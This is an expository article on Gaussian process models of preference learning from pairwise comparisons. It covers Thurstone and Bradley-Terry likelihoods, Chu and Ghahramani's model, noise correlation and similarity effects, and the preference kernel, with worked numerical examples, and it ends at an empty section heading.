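# Gaussian process models of preferences learned from pairwise comparisons

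## Comparisons, hidden utilities and Gaussian processes

Preference learning, a part of statistics and machine learning, uses a limited number of a person's choices to infer what they prefer and predict choices they have not yet made. The data are usually comparisons in which a person sees two options, a and b, and says whether they prefer a to b. The standard models explain these answers with a utility function, a hidden function $f$ that assigns higher numbers to more preferred options. A Gaussian process model adds a probability distribution over possible utility functions, so an answer about one pair also shifts the predictions for pairs that nobody has compared.

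Statisticians have worked with paired comparisons for about a century. The applications Bradley lists in *Paired Comparisons* are mostly in food technology, marketing research and sport. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, add wine tasting, university rankings, chess ratings and the development of large language models, where reward models use the same basic formula to learn from human comparisons.

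### Why ask for comparisons

Ratings can carry more information than comparisons. A score between 0 and 100 can take about a hundred values and a comparison only two, and anyone who has the scores can sort them to get comparisons. But people use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a scale of 1 to 5, and the share of scores each gave at the two extremes ranged from 10% to 81%. When annotators compared pairs instead, their rankings were closer to the group's consensus (rank correlations of 0.777 to 0.923, against 0.714 to 0.870 for scores). Their habits still differed, since some never declared a tie and one did so on about a quarter of the pairs.

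Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested scoring against comparing. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid jobs. Each worker received at random either a version that asked for numbers or one that asked which of two items had the larger number. The researchers converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. For taglines and search results, which have no true answer, they counted how often workers disagreed with each other.

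| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring, then converting | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
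| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing items produced lower error and took less time than scoring them in all seven experiments. If people compared two items by mentally scoring each and choosing the higher score, asking them to compare directly should not improve accuracy. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare items this way.

Each comparison still provides only one bit of information, so this doesn't quite settle which format is better. In their theoretical analysis, the error of the final estimates depends on the number of items and answers in the same way under both formats. Comparisons therefore give more accurate estimates when the noise in each answer is low enough, but the constants in the bounds are too loose to show exactly how low. They recommend trying both formats on a few items with known answers.

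Later evidence on speed is mixed. In a small survey reported in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), raters took 13.89 seconds to compare abstract works and 25.32 seconds to score them. The gap was wider for representational art, at 7.53 seconds to compare and 29.23 to score. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that comparisons gave more reliable answers but no significant time savings among eight participants, who read about twice as much text for each comparison as for each rating.

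Ratings are also still useful. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) uses a few cheap thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to sort a large pool roughly, then uses comparisons to order the close contenders.

### From utilities to choice probabilities

A person who answers the same question twice may answer it differently. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, built a model on this fact in 1927. A handwriting specimen, in Thurstone's example, makes an impression of excellence on the judge, and the impression fluctuates from one occasion to the next around a typical value. The judge prefers whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment. Economists call models of this kind random utility models. Write the impression of option a as $f(a) + \varepsilon_a$, where $\varepsilon_a$ is the noise. The person then prefers a to b exactly when

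$$\varepsilon_b - \varepsilon_a < f(a) - f(b).$$

Thurstone took the noise to be Gaussian. In the simplest version, which Thurstone labelled Case V, the noise is independent for the two options and has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for both. The difference of the two noises then has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{f(a) - f(b)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

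where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$. This is the probit likelihood, "likelihood" meaning the probability of an answer given the hidden utilities. Thurstone used the formula in reverse. If a judge picks a over b in 76% of trials, then $\Phi(z) = 0.76$ gives $z \approx 0.71$, and multiplying by 1.4142 puts the two options 1.0 apart, measured in units of $\sigma$.

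Thurstone warned against assuming equal noise without an experimental test. His full law also allows the two noises to be correlated. A judge in a generous mood sees both specimens as better than usual, and the shared increase cancels in the subtraction. Consistent leniency cancels in the same way, so it biases ratings but not comparisons.

The other common model gives each option a positive strength $\pi$ and sets

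$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{\pi_a}{\pi_a + \pi_b}.$$

An option of strength 3 beats an option of strength 1 three times in four. Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, which is why it carries their names. With $\pi = e^{f}$ it becomes the logistic likelihood:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(f(a) - f(b))}}.$$

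Thurstone's story of fluctuating impressions leads here too, with a different noise. As Hamilton and colleagues explain, an impression that averages many small influences tends towards a Gaussian distribution, while one that follows the largest of them often tends towards a Gumbel distribution. With Gumbel noise the impression of a falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-\pi_a e^{-x})$. The chance that a makes the stronger impression is an integral over all values of $x$, and the substitution $t = e^{-x}$ reduces it to one line:

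$$\int_0^\infty \pi_a\, e^{-(\pi_a + \pi_b)t}\, dt = \frac{\pi_a}{\pi_a + \pi_b}.$$

The choice between the probit and logistic formulas rarely matters much. For utility differences of 1, 2 and 3, the probit formula with $\sigma = 1$ gives probabilities of 0.760, 0.921 and 0.983, and the logistic formula gives 0.731, 0.881 and 0.953. Most of that gap is a difference of units, since multiplying the utilities by 1.2 changes the logistic values to 0.769, 0.917 and 0.973. The remaining difference is in the tail, where the logistic model gives slightly more probability to surprising answers. Hamilton and colleagues note that the fitted models are usually very similar.

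### Only differences count

Both formulas depend on the utilities only through the difference $f(a) - f(b)$. Adding 100 to every utility leaves every probability unchanged, so comparisons alone can't show whether a person likes all the options or dislikes them all. Modellers fix the zero by convention. Thurstone gave one specimen the value zero, and Shah and colleagues require the utilities to sum to zero. The unit is also a convention, since doubling $\sigma$ and all the utilities leaves the probabilities unchanged.

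Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, point out that perfectly consistent preferences determine utilities only up to their order, because any increasing transformation of $f$ represents the same preferences. If someone always picks a over b, we can't tell how much better a is for them. Noise in the choices helps, because the rate at which they pick a, say 76% of the time, indicates the size of the difference, provided the noise model is right.

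A more serious gap arises when people compare A with B, and C with D, but never an option from the first pair with one from the second. Adding a constant to the utilities of A and B alone then leaves the probability of every answer unchanged, so the answers give no information about how A ranks against C. Shah and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the comparisons link all the items. In the classical models, each option's utility is a separate free parameter, so an answer about A and B gives no information about C even if C is almost identical to A. To learn about C from that answer, a model must assume that similar options have similar utilities.

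### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is one way to make that assumption exact. It is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, chapter *Regression*). A mean function and a kernel fully specify the process. The mean function gives the expected value of $f$ at each point before any data arrive, and modellers usually set it to zero everywhere. The kernel $k(a, b)$ gives the covariance between $f(a)$ and $f(b)$, that is, how strongly a high value at one point goes with a high value at the other.

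The most widely used kernel is the squared exponential. For options at positions $x_a$ and $x_b$ on a line, and with the variance of each utility set to 1, it is

$$k(a, b) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x_a - x_b)^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The parameter $\ell$ is the length scale, roughly how far the input must move before the function can change much. A random function from this process crosses zero going upward about once every $2\pi\ell$ units, or every 6.3 units when $\ell = 1$.

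A formula for similarity is a valid kernel only if it is positive semidefinite, meaning that $\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j k(x_i, x_j)$ is at least zero for every choice of points $x_i$ and weights $w_i$. This condition is needed because the double sum is the variance of the weighted sum of utilities $\sum_i w_i f(x_i)$, and a variance cannot be negative.

Four options will serve as the example from here on. A sits at position 0, B at 2, C at 0.2 and D at 2.2, and the length scale is 1. The position could be any single feature, such as the sweetness of a drink. For A and C the kernel is $\exp(-0.2^2/2) = 0.980$, and the full table is:

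| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.135 | 0.980 | 0.089 |
| **B** | 0.135 | 1 | 0.198 | 0.980 |
| **C** | 0.980 | 0.198 | 1 | 0.135 |
| **D** | 0.089 | 0.980 | 0.135 | 1 |

The utilities of A and C are strongly correlated, as are those of B and D, but the two groups are only weakly correlated with each other. These numbers reflect an assumption about how quickly a person's taste changes along the line. With a length scale of 0.1, the value for A and C would drop to 0.135. With a length scale of 10, the value for A and B would rise to 0.980, and all four options would be nearly interchangeable. Modellers commonly choose the length scale that makes the observed data most probable, averaging over all the functions the process allows.

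### Learning from a direct observation

Suppose for a moment that someone could measure a utility, and found that $f(A)$ is exactly 1. To see what this implies for C, split its utility into a part that follows A and a remainder:

$$f(C) = k(A, C)\, f(A) + R.$$

The remainder $R$ has zero covariance with $f(A)$, because $k(A,C) - k(A,C) \cdot 1 = 0$. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so $R$ still has mean zero and variance $1 - k(A, C)^2$ after we learn $f(A)$. Given $f(A) = 1$, the utility of C therefore has mean 0.98 and variance $1 - 0.980^2 \approx 0.04$. Its 95% range was about −2 to 2 before the measurement and is about 0.6 to 1.4 after it.

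The same calculation gives B a mean of 0.135 and a variance of 0.98, hardly different from the 0 and 1 it started with. D changes even less, to a mean of 0.089 and a variance of 0.99. The variances do not depend on the value measured at A. If that value had been −3, the mean for C would be −2.94 and its variance would still be 0.04.

With several observations, and with Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$ in each, the same argument in matrix form gives the posterior, the distribution over functions once the data are in:

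$$\text{mean of } f(x) = k(x, X)\,(K + s^2 I)^{-1}\, y,$$

$$\text{variance of } f(x) = k(x, x) - k(x, X)\,(K + s^2 I)^{-1}\, k(X, x).$$

Here $X$ denotes the observed points, $y$ the observed values, $K$ the matrix of kernel values among those points, and $I$ the identity matrix. If the measurement at A had noise of variance 0.25, then for C the mean would fall to 0.78 and the variance would rise to 0.23.

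All of this requires the numbers in $y$, which a comparison does not provide. Azzimonti (2024), in *A short overview of preference learning with Gaussian process based approaches*, raises the same problem right after these formulas. A person who prefers A to B has not revealed the value of $f(A)$, or even its sign. The answer is a yes or no that depends on the difference between the two utilities and may be wrong. Adding 100 to the whole function does not change the probability of the answer, so any belief about the overall level has to come from the prior.

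## A Gaussian process prior on a hidden utility function

A comparison shows only which of two noisy impressions was stronger. Chu and Ghahramani (2005) showed how to update a Gaussian process from that information alone in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*. They kept the prior on the utility function and replaced direct measurements of utility with Thurstone's model of noisy choice. Benavoli and Azzimonti credit them with the first Gaussian process approach to preferences, and build several variants with the same prior but different likelihoods.

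### The model

The data are $m$ comparisons, and in comparison $i$ the person preferred option $v_i$ to option $u_i$. Each option is a list of features, such as the sweetness and price of a drink. The prior on the utility function $f$ is a Gaussian process with mean zero and, in the simplest version, the squared exponential kernel.

If people never made mistakes, they would prefer $v$ to $u$ with probability 1 whenever $f(v)$ was the larger utility, and with probability 0 otherwise. One slip could then leave no utility function that fits all the answers. Chu and Ghahramani therefore add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of the two utilities, which gives Thurstone's Case V formula. They also treat the answers as independent once $f$ is fixed, so the probability of the whole data set is a product:

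$$P(\text{data} \mid f) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\frac{f(v_i) - f(u_i)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right).$$

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this product. With $\sigma = 0.5$, that answer contributes a factor of 0.921 for a function that puts $v$ one unit above $u$, and 0.079 for a function that puts it one unit below. The answer therefore increases the plausibility of the first function relative to the second by a factor of about twelve.

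The resulting posterior is not Gaussian, so Chu and Ghahramani approximate it with a Gaussian centred on its peak (the Laplace approximation). For a new pair of options a and b, that Gaussian has means $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$, variances $\Sigma_{aa}$ and $\Sigma_{bb}$, and covariance $\Sigma_{ab}$. The predicted probability is

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b \mid \text{data}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2 + \Sigma_{aa} + \Sigma_{bb} - 2\Sigma_{ab}}}\right).$$

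The $2\sigma^2$ term is the noise in the person's next answer, and the other terms are the remaining uncertainty about the utility difference. The covariance matters because comparisons cannot determine the overall level of $f$. Uncertainty about that level adds the same amount to both variances and to the covariance, so it cancels.

### What one answer changes

In an example with a length scale of 1 and $\sigma = 0.5$, the options A, B, C and D are at positions 0, 2, 0.2 and 2.2, and a person prefers A to B. The posterior means and variances have exact formulas for a single comparison.

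The noisy margin $M$ is $f(A) - f(B)$ plus the difference of the two noises. The kernel gives the utility difference a variance of $1 + 1 - 2(0.135) = 1.73$ and the noise adds 0.5, so $M$ has variance 2.23 and standard deviation 1.49. We learn from the answer only that $M$ is positive. A zero-mean Gaussian variable known to be positive has a mean of $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.798$ standard deviations, which is 1.19 here. The mean of each utility then shifts in proportion to that utility's covariance with $M$. For A the covariance is $1 - 0.135 = 0.865$, so the mean of its utility rises to $(0.865 / 2.23) \times 1.19 = 0.46$ and the variance falls by $(2/\pi) \times 0.865^2 / 2.23 = 0.21$.

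| Option | Mean before | Mean after | Variance before | Variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.46 | 1 | 0.79 |
| B | 0 | −0.46 | 1 | 0.79 |
| C | 0 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.83 |
| D | 0 | −0.48 | 1 | 0.77 |

The means of C and D have moved almost as far as those of A and B, even though nobody has asked about C or D. The covariance between C and D is now 0.33, so the formula divides the difference in their means, 0.89, by $\sqrt{0.5 + 0.83 + 0.77 - 0.67} = 1.20$. The probability that the person prefers C to D rises from 0.50 to 0.77. Leaving out the covariance would give 0.73.

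The effect is larger for A and C. Each of their utilities still has a variance of about 0.8, but their covariance is 0.79, so the difference between them has a variance of only 0.04. We have little idea how much the person likes either one, but we can be fairly sure they like the two about equally.

### Length scale and noise level

How far an answer carries over depends on the hyperparameters, the few numbers that fix the kernel and the noise. The same answer about A and B gives these predictions for C and D:

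| Length scale | Noise $\sigma$ | Probability of preferring C to D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.52 |

With more noise, each answer gives less information about the underlying utilities. The answer also doesn't carry over to other comparisons at either extreme length scale. At 0.1, A's utility gives little information about C's. At 10, the four options have nearly equal utilities, so the answer is mostly noise.

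The unit of utility is a convention, so only one of the noise and the spread of the utilities needs to be fitted. Chu and Ghahramani fix the prior variance at 1 and fit $\sigma$. Benavoli and Azzimonti divide the utilities by $\sigma$ and fit the prior variance instead. Chu and Ghahramani choose the hyperparameters in the usual way, by making the observed answers as probable as possible. They recommend starting the search from several points because it can stop at different solutions.

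With several features, one length scale for all of them is a strong assumption. A drinker may care a lot about sweetness and not at all about the colour of the label. Automatic relevance determination gives each feature its own length scale:

$$k(a, b) = \exp\!\left(-\sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{(x_{a,j} - x_{b,j})^2}{2\ell_j^2}\right).$$

If the fitted length scale for label colour is very large, two drinks that differ only in colour have nearly the same utility, which effectively removes the feature from the model. Using a separate length scale for each of the $d$ features requires $d + 1$ hyperparameters, including the noise, while the simpler kernel needs two.

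### Tests on converted ratings

Chu and Ghahramani tested the model on five standard data sets for predicting numbers, such as house prices in Boston. They turned the numbers into comparisons by treating the option with the higher value as the preferred one. For each data set, they randomly drew 20,000 test pairs and between 100 and 1,000 training pairs, and repeated the draw 20 times. They compared the model with constraint classification, which turns each comparison into two labelled examples and trains a support vector machine, a widely used classifier, to separate them. The table shows the average percentage of test pairs that each method got wrong.

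| Data set | Training pairs | Features | Support vector machine | Gaussian process, one length scale | Gaussian process, one per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyrimidines | 100 | 27 | 16.01 | 14.43 | 16.56 |
| Triazines | 300 | 60 | 20.37 | 17.78 | 18.26 |
| MachineCpu | 500 | 6 | 15.31 | 12.12 | 12.86 |
| BostonHouse | 700 | 13 | 13.30 | 12.85 | 10.44 |
| Abalone | 1,000 | 10 | 18.76 | 17.29 | 17.35 |

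The Gaussian process with one length scale had the lower error on all five data sets, and the gain was statistically significant on Triazines, MachineCpu and Abalone. Separate length scales clearly helped only on BostonHouse. They increased the error on Pyrimidines, probably because 100 answers are too few to fit 28 hyperparameters.

These comparisons came from sorting numbers, not from people, so they never contradict each other. The experiment shows that the model can recover an ordering from features and a limited number of pairs, but it doesn't test whether the noise term describes human mistakes. The model can handle error-free answers because the probit likelihood approaches the strict 0-or-1 rule as $\sigma$ goes to zero, as Benavoli and Azzimonti show.

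Another of Chu and Ghahramani's experiments used data closer to human judgement. Experts had graded 201 medical documents as definitely, possibly or not relevant to a query, and the researchers paired documents with different grades. The two methods performed about equally well. The researchers were still converting grades into preferences, and they left out pairs with equal grades, which people would presumably find hardest to order.

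### Noise that lasts from one comparison to the next

Writing the likelihood as a product assumes that the noise is independent across comparisons. Suppose x, y and z have equal utilities. With independent noise, a person prefers x to both y and z with probability $1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/4$. If the noise on x is instead drawn once and used in both comparisons, x wins both when its noisy utility is the highest of the three, which happens with probability 1/3.

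Benavoli and Azzimonti illustrate the consequences by simulating a person's preferences about home temperature. They added a single random disturbance, such as a draught might cause, to the utility of each whole-degree temperature from 10 to 25, then generated 80 comparisons from the disturbed utilities. The product model fitted the disturbances as if they were real preferences, and its uncertainty was too small. A model with one noise variable per temperature, shared by all comparisons involving that temperature, avoided this. The two models are equivalent when each option appears in only one comparison.

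When a person answers many questions about the same few options in one sitting, repeating a question adds less information than the product formula implies.

### Similar options are easier to compare

Chu and Ghahramani's model also gives every pair the same amount of noise, so two pairs with the same utility gap must have the same error rate, however different the options look. Experiments contradict this. In 1969 Amos Tversky and Edward Russo showed pairs of rectangles to prison inmates in Michigan and asked which had the larger area. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes three of the rectangles, one slightly larger than the other two, which had equal areas. Inmates picked the largest correctly 85% of the time when the other rectangle had a similar shape, and 67% of the time when the shapes differed more. In the probit formula these rates correspond to 1.04 and 0.44 standard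 deviations, so the noise in the utility difference must be about 2.4 times as large for the dissimilar pair.

Thurstone's full law has room for this. If the noises on the two options have standard deviations $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ and correlation $r$, then

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{f(a) - f(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 - 2r\,\sigma_a \sigma_b}}\right).$$

If the utility gap and both standard deviations are 0.5, the person picks the better option 76% of the time when $r = 0$. When $r = 0.8$, most of the noise cancels and the rate rises to 94%. Thurstone also considered negative correlation, which lowers the rate to 72% at $r = -0.5$. An unusually fine specimen can make the one beside it look worse, and he expected this contrast to be stronger for weights and shades of grey than for handwriting.

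For the rectangles, a correlation of zero for the dissimilar pair and 0.82 for the similar pair would reproduce both results. But Thurstone saw that the problem can't be solved if every pair has its own correlation, because each observed proportion then adds an unknown. He therefore assumed the same correlation for every pair. When the noise levels are also equal, this assumption only changes the unit of the scale, so it can't explain the rectangles. Explaining them requires correlations that vary between pairs in some restricted way, for example as a function of the options' features. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, study how hard it is, statistically and computationally, to learn such correlations for AI reward models.

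The Bayesian probit, which Natenzon (2019) introduced in *Random Choice and Learning*, treats the correlation as a measure of how easy two options are to compare. The chooser receives one noisy signal about each option, with correlated noise, combines the signals with a prior by Bayes' rule, and picks the option with the highest expected utility. For two options with equal noise this reduces to Thurstone's law:

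$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{f(a) - f(b)}{\sigma\sqrt{2(1 - r_{ab})}}\right).$$

Setting $r_{ab} = 0$ gives Chu and Ghahramani's likelihood. With three options, the Bayesian step changes the choices too. Suppose the chooser can tell that A is better than C but cannot compare B with either. Three of the six possible rankings remain, and A comes first in two of them. An inferior option that is easy to compare with A therefore makes A more attractive.

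Natenzon's example is an experiment in which female túngara frogs chose between male calls from loudspeakers. They chose B over A in 63% of trials, A over C in 84%, and B over C in 69%. From the first two results, the Case V formula puts B above A by 0.33 standard deviations and A above C by 0.99, so it predicts that B beats C in 91% of trials, far above the observed 69%. In *Preference reversal or limited sampling?*, Natenzon (2016) estimates a noise correlation of 0.95 between A and C and zero between B and C. When all three calls played, the frogs chose A more often than B, as the Bayesian step predicts. But the model has seven adjustable numbers for six observed proportions, so its close fit is weak evidence on its own.

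A broader argument against equal noise comes from an old example that He and Natenzon retell. A child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony, but will always take a bicycle with a bell over the same bicycle without one. If every pair has the same noise, the child must also choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony every time, which is absurd. In general, equal noise implies that if a beats b with probability 0.6 and b beats c with probability 0.8, then a beats c with probability at least 0.8. Real choices often break this rule. He and Natenzon prove that dividing the utility gap by a distance between the options weakens the requirement, so that a need only beat c with probability above 0.6. They also prove that any set of choice probabilities that meets this weaker requirement, as the frogs' choices do, fits some model of this kind.

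Shubatt and Yang (2024) report the largest experiments on this question in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*. They divide the difference in value between two options by a measure of how dissimilar their features are. Suppose one phone plan costs $10 less in fixed fees than another but $6 more in data. The difference in value is $4, the total dissimilarity is $16, and the ratio is 0.25. If the first plan were $4 cheaper in fees and otherwise identical, the ratio would be 1. In 662 phone-plan problems with a correct answer, the average error rate was about 5% near a ratio of 1 and roughly five times as high at the lowest ratios. The relationship did not change when they controlled for the difference in value. They found similar patterns in choices between delayed payments and between lotteries, though an "error" there means a departure from a fitted model of the participants' preferences.

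### Two kinds of similarity

Similarity between options affects the accuracy of comparisons in two opposing ways. Under the base kernel, similar options tend to have similar utilities, and the small gap makes them hard to compare. But the noise correlation makes similar options easier to compare for a given gap. Natenzon (2015), in *Comment on "Irrationality in mate choice revealed by túngara frogs"*, warns that similarity can raise or lower accuracy overall unless the gap is held fixed.

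With $\sigma = 0.5$ and independent noise, a person whose utilities come from the prior would pick the better of A and C 59% of the time on average, and the better of A and B 84%. If the noise correlation for each pair instead equals its kernel value (0.980 for A and C, 0.135 for A and B), the utility gap and the noise shrink together as options become more alike, and the average accuracy is 85% for both pairs.

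If a person compares two very similar drinks and the noise in their utilities is independent, the answer is close to a coin toss and barely changes the posterior. With correlated noise, the same answer can be reliable evidence about a small difference. Chu and Ghahramani's model could allow for this by replacing $2\sigma^2$ with $2\sigma^2(1 - r_{ab})$ for each pair, but the correlation $r_{ab}$ would then have to be specified or learned.

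A simpler remedy is to ask people how sure they are. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026) describes a system for personalising vibrations in which users rate their confidence in each comparison from 1 to 5. The likelihood assigns more noise to the less confident answers. Shubatt and Yang's results give some support to this approach, since participants reported more uncertainty on the problems where they made more errors. But the confidence rating reintroduces a numerical scale, which different people may use differently.

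### Differences too small to notice

Sometimes a person cannot tell two options apart. Benavoli and Azzimonti model this with a threshold $\delta$, the just noticeable difference, which the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed for utilities in 1956. The person states a preference for a over b only if $f(a) > f(b) + \delta$, and reports no noticeable difference if the two utilities differ by $\delta$ or less.

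This kind of indifference is not transitive. With $\delta = 1$ and utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, the person can't tell the first option from the second, or the second from the third, but does prefer the third to the first. These answers are consistent under the threshold rule, where each "no difference" answer limits the utility gap to between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. They would contradict each other if "no difference" meant equal utility.

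In the home-temperature example, Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated 19 questions with a threshold of 0.025. Seventeen produced a preference. The other two, which compared 15 with 19 degrees and 19 with 21, produced no noticeable difference. They also simulated a person who had to choose every time, with errors that follow the probit formula, and that person made mistakes on only those two pairs. Forcing a choice turns a small difference into a noisy answer, which the probit model can still use if its noise level is right.

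The strict threshold rule has no room for mistakes, so answers that contradict each other can leave no utility function that fits. Adding Gaussian noise to both utilities solves this:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{f(a) - f(b) - \delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right).$$

The probability of "no difference" is one minus the sum of the probabilities of the two preferences. With $\delta = \sigma = 0.5$, a person facing two options of equal utility reports no difference 52% of the time and picks each option 24% of the time. The threshold probably also has to vary between people, since the annotators in the study of aesthetic judgements differed widely in how often they declared a tie.

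## How a kernel over pairs encodes similarity and its opposite

In Chu and Ghahramani's model, an answer about A and B changes the prediction for C and D because it shifts the utilities of all four options. A kernel over pairs of options links the two comparisons directly. It assigns any two comparisons a number that is positive if they should tend to have the same answer, negative if they should tend to have opposite answers, and zero if neither helps predict the other.

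### The covariance of two differences

The probability of an answer depends on the utilities only through their difference, so we can work with the preference function

$$g(a, b) = f(a) - f(b).$$

Its sign shows which option the person prefers and its size shows how strongly. If $f$ is a Gaussian process then $g$ is one too, because sums and differences of jointly Gaussian variables are jointly Gaussian. The mean of $g(a, b)$ is the difference between the prior means of the two utilities, which is zero in the usual case. Its kernel is a covariance of two differences:

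$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Cov}[g(a,b),\, g(c,d)] &= \text{Cov}[f(a) - f(b),\; f(c) - f(d)] \\
&= \text{Cov}[f(a), f(c)] + \text{Cov}[f(b), f(d)] - \text{Cov}[f(a), f(d)] - \text{Cov}[f(b), f(c)] \\
&= k(a,c) + k(b,d) - k(a,d) - k(b,c).
\end{aligned}
$$

The two positive terms measure the similarity between options in the same position, first with first and second with second, and the two negative terms measure the similarity between options in different positions.

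The four options from before are A at 0, B at 2, C at 0.2 and D at 2.2. With a length scale of 1, the covariance between (A, B) and (C, D) is $0.980 + 0.980 - 0.089 - 0.198 = 1.67$. The variance of $g(a, b)$ is $k(a,a) + k(b,b) - 2k(a,b)$, which is 1.73 for both pairs. The correlation between the two comparisons is therefore $1.67 / 1.73 = 0.97$.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues derived this kernel from Chu and Ghahramani's model in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011). Houlsby, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues named it the preference kernel in *Collaborative Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning* (2012). They noted that it also follows from large-margin classification, the approach behind support vector machines, but knew of no earlier use in a Gaussian process model.

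Researchers who study bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks options and learns from the feedback, call the same formula the dueling kernel. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025) takes it from a 2024 paper by Pásztor and colleagues. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) and *A Finite Time Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* use it under that name.

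### Preference learning as classification

Binary classification is the task of sorting inputs into two classes. If the input is a pair (a, b) and the class is the answer to "is a preferred to b?", then learning preferences is a classification problem. Houlsby and colleagues choose the unit of utility so that $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma = 1$, which turns Thurstone's formula into

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \Phi(g(a, b)).$$

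This is the standard likelihood for Gaussian process classification. The only unusual part is the kernel.

The predictions are the same as before, since $g$ is just another way of writing the utility differences. One advantage of the new form, according to Benavoli and Azzimonti, is that existing classification methods and software work without changes. The 2012 paper also used the simpler likelihood to model many users at once.

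*Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (2023) explains that most early methods treated preference learning as classification, but the resulting classifiers did not necessarily give consistent answers when the two options swapped places. Suppose a classifier joins the features of the two options into one list and uses the ordinary squared exponential kernel. For pairs (a, b) and (c, d), that kernel equals $k(a,c)\,k(b,d)$. It gives a reasonable 0.96 for (A, B) and (C, D), but only 0.02 for (A, B) and (D, C), so it treats the reversed question as almost unrelated. After one answer in favour of A over B, this classifier gives C a 66% chance of beating D and D a 50% chance of beating C.

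In *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2022) describe a common workaround, which is to train the classifier on each pair in both orders, with opposite labels, and then average the two outputs. This doubles the training data, and they consider its theoretical basis questionable.

With the preference kernel, each comparison is entered only once, in either order. Benavoli and Azzimonti put the preferred option first in every pair, so every training example has the same label. An ordinary classifier could fit such data by always predicting that label, but the preference kernel rules this out because $g(b, a) = -g(a, b)$ for every function the prior allows.

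### Why the formula is a valid kernel

The preference kernel is the covariance of $g$, so it is positive semidefinite, as every valid kernel must be. A second proof uses feature vectors, which also help show what the kernel does.

Every valid base kernel is an inner product $k(a, b) = \varphi(a) \cdot \varphi(b)$ for some list of features $\varphi$, which may be infinitely long. For the squared exponential kernel on a line with length scale 1, one such list is

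$$\varphi_n(x) = e^{-x^2/2}\, \frac{x^n}{\sqrt{n!}}, \qquad n = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$$

Multiplying each feature of $x$ by the matching feature of $y$ and adding the products gives $e^{-x^2/2 - y^2/2}\sum_n (xy)^n/n!$. The series equals $e^{xy}$, so the whole expression is $e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$, as required.

Expanding the product below gives the same four terms as the covariance calculation:

$$k(a,c) + k(b,d) - k(a,d) - k(b,c) = \big(\varphi(a) - \varphi(b)\big) \cdot \big(\varphi(c) - \varphi(d)\big).$$

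For any pairs $(a_i, b_i)$ and weights $w_i$, the double sum in the validity condition is then a squared length:

$$\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j \big(\varphi(a_i) - \varphi(b_i)\big) \cdot \big(\varphi(a_j) - \varphi(b_j)\big) = \Big\| \sum_i w_i \big(\varphi(a_i) - \varphi(b_i)\big) \Big\|^2 \geq 0.$$

*Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) uses this form of the kernel with features that come from a neural network.

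Each option can be drawn as a point in feature space, and the comparison (a, b) as an arrow from b to a. The squared length of the arrow is the prior variance of $g(a, b)$, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows is the correlation between the comparisons. The arrows for (A, B) and (C, D) are both 1.32 long, and the angle between them is about 15 degrees.

Adding the same amount to every utility leaves the differences between utilities unchanged, so their arbitrary zero point has no effect on the preference kernel.

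### Similar pairs and reversed pairs

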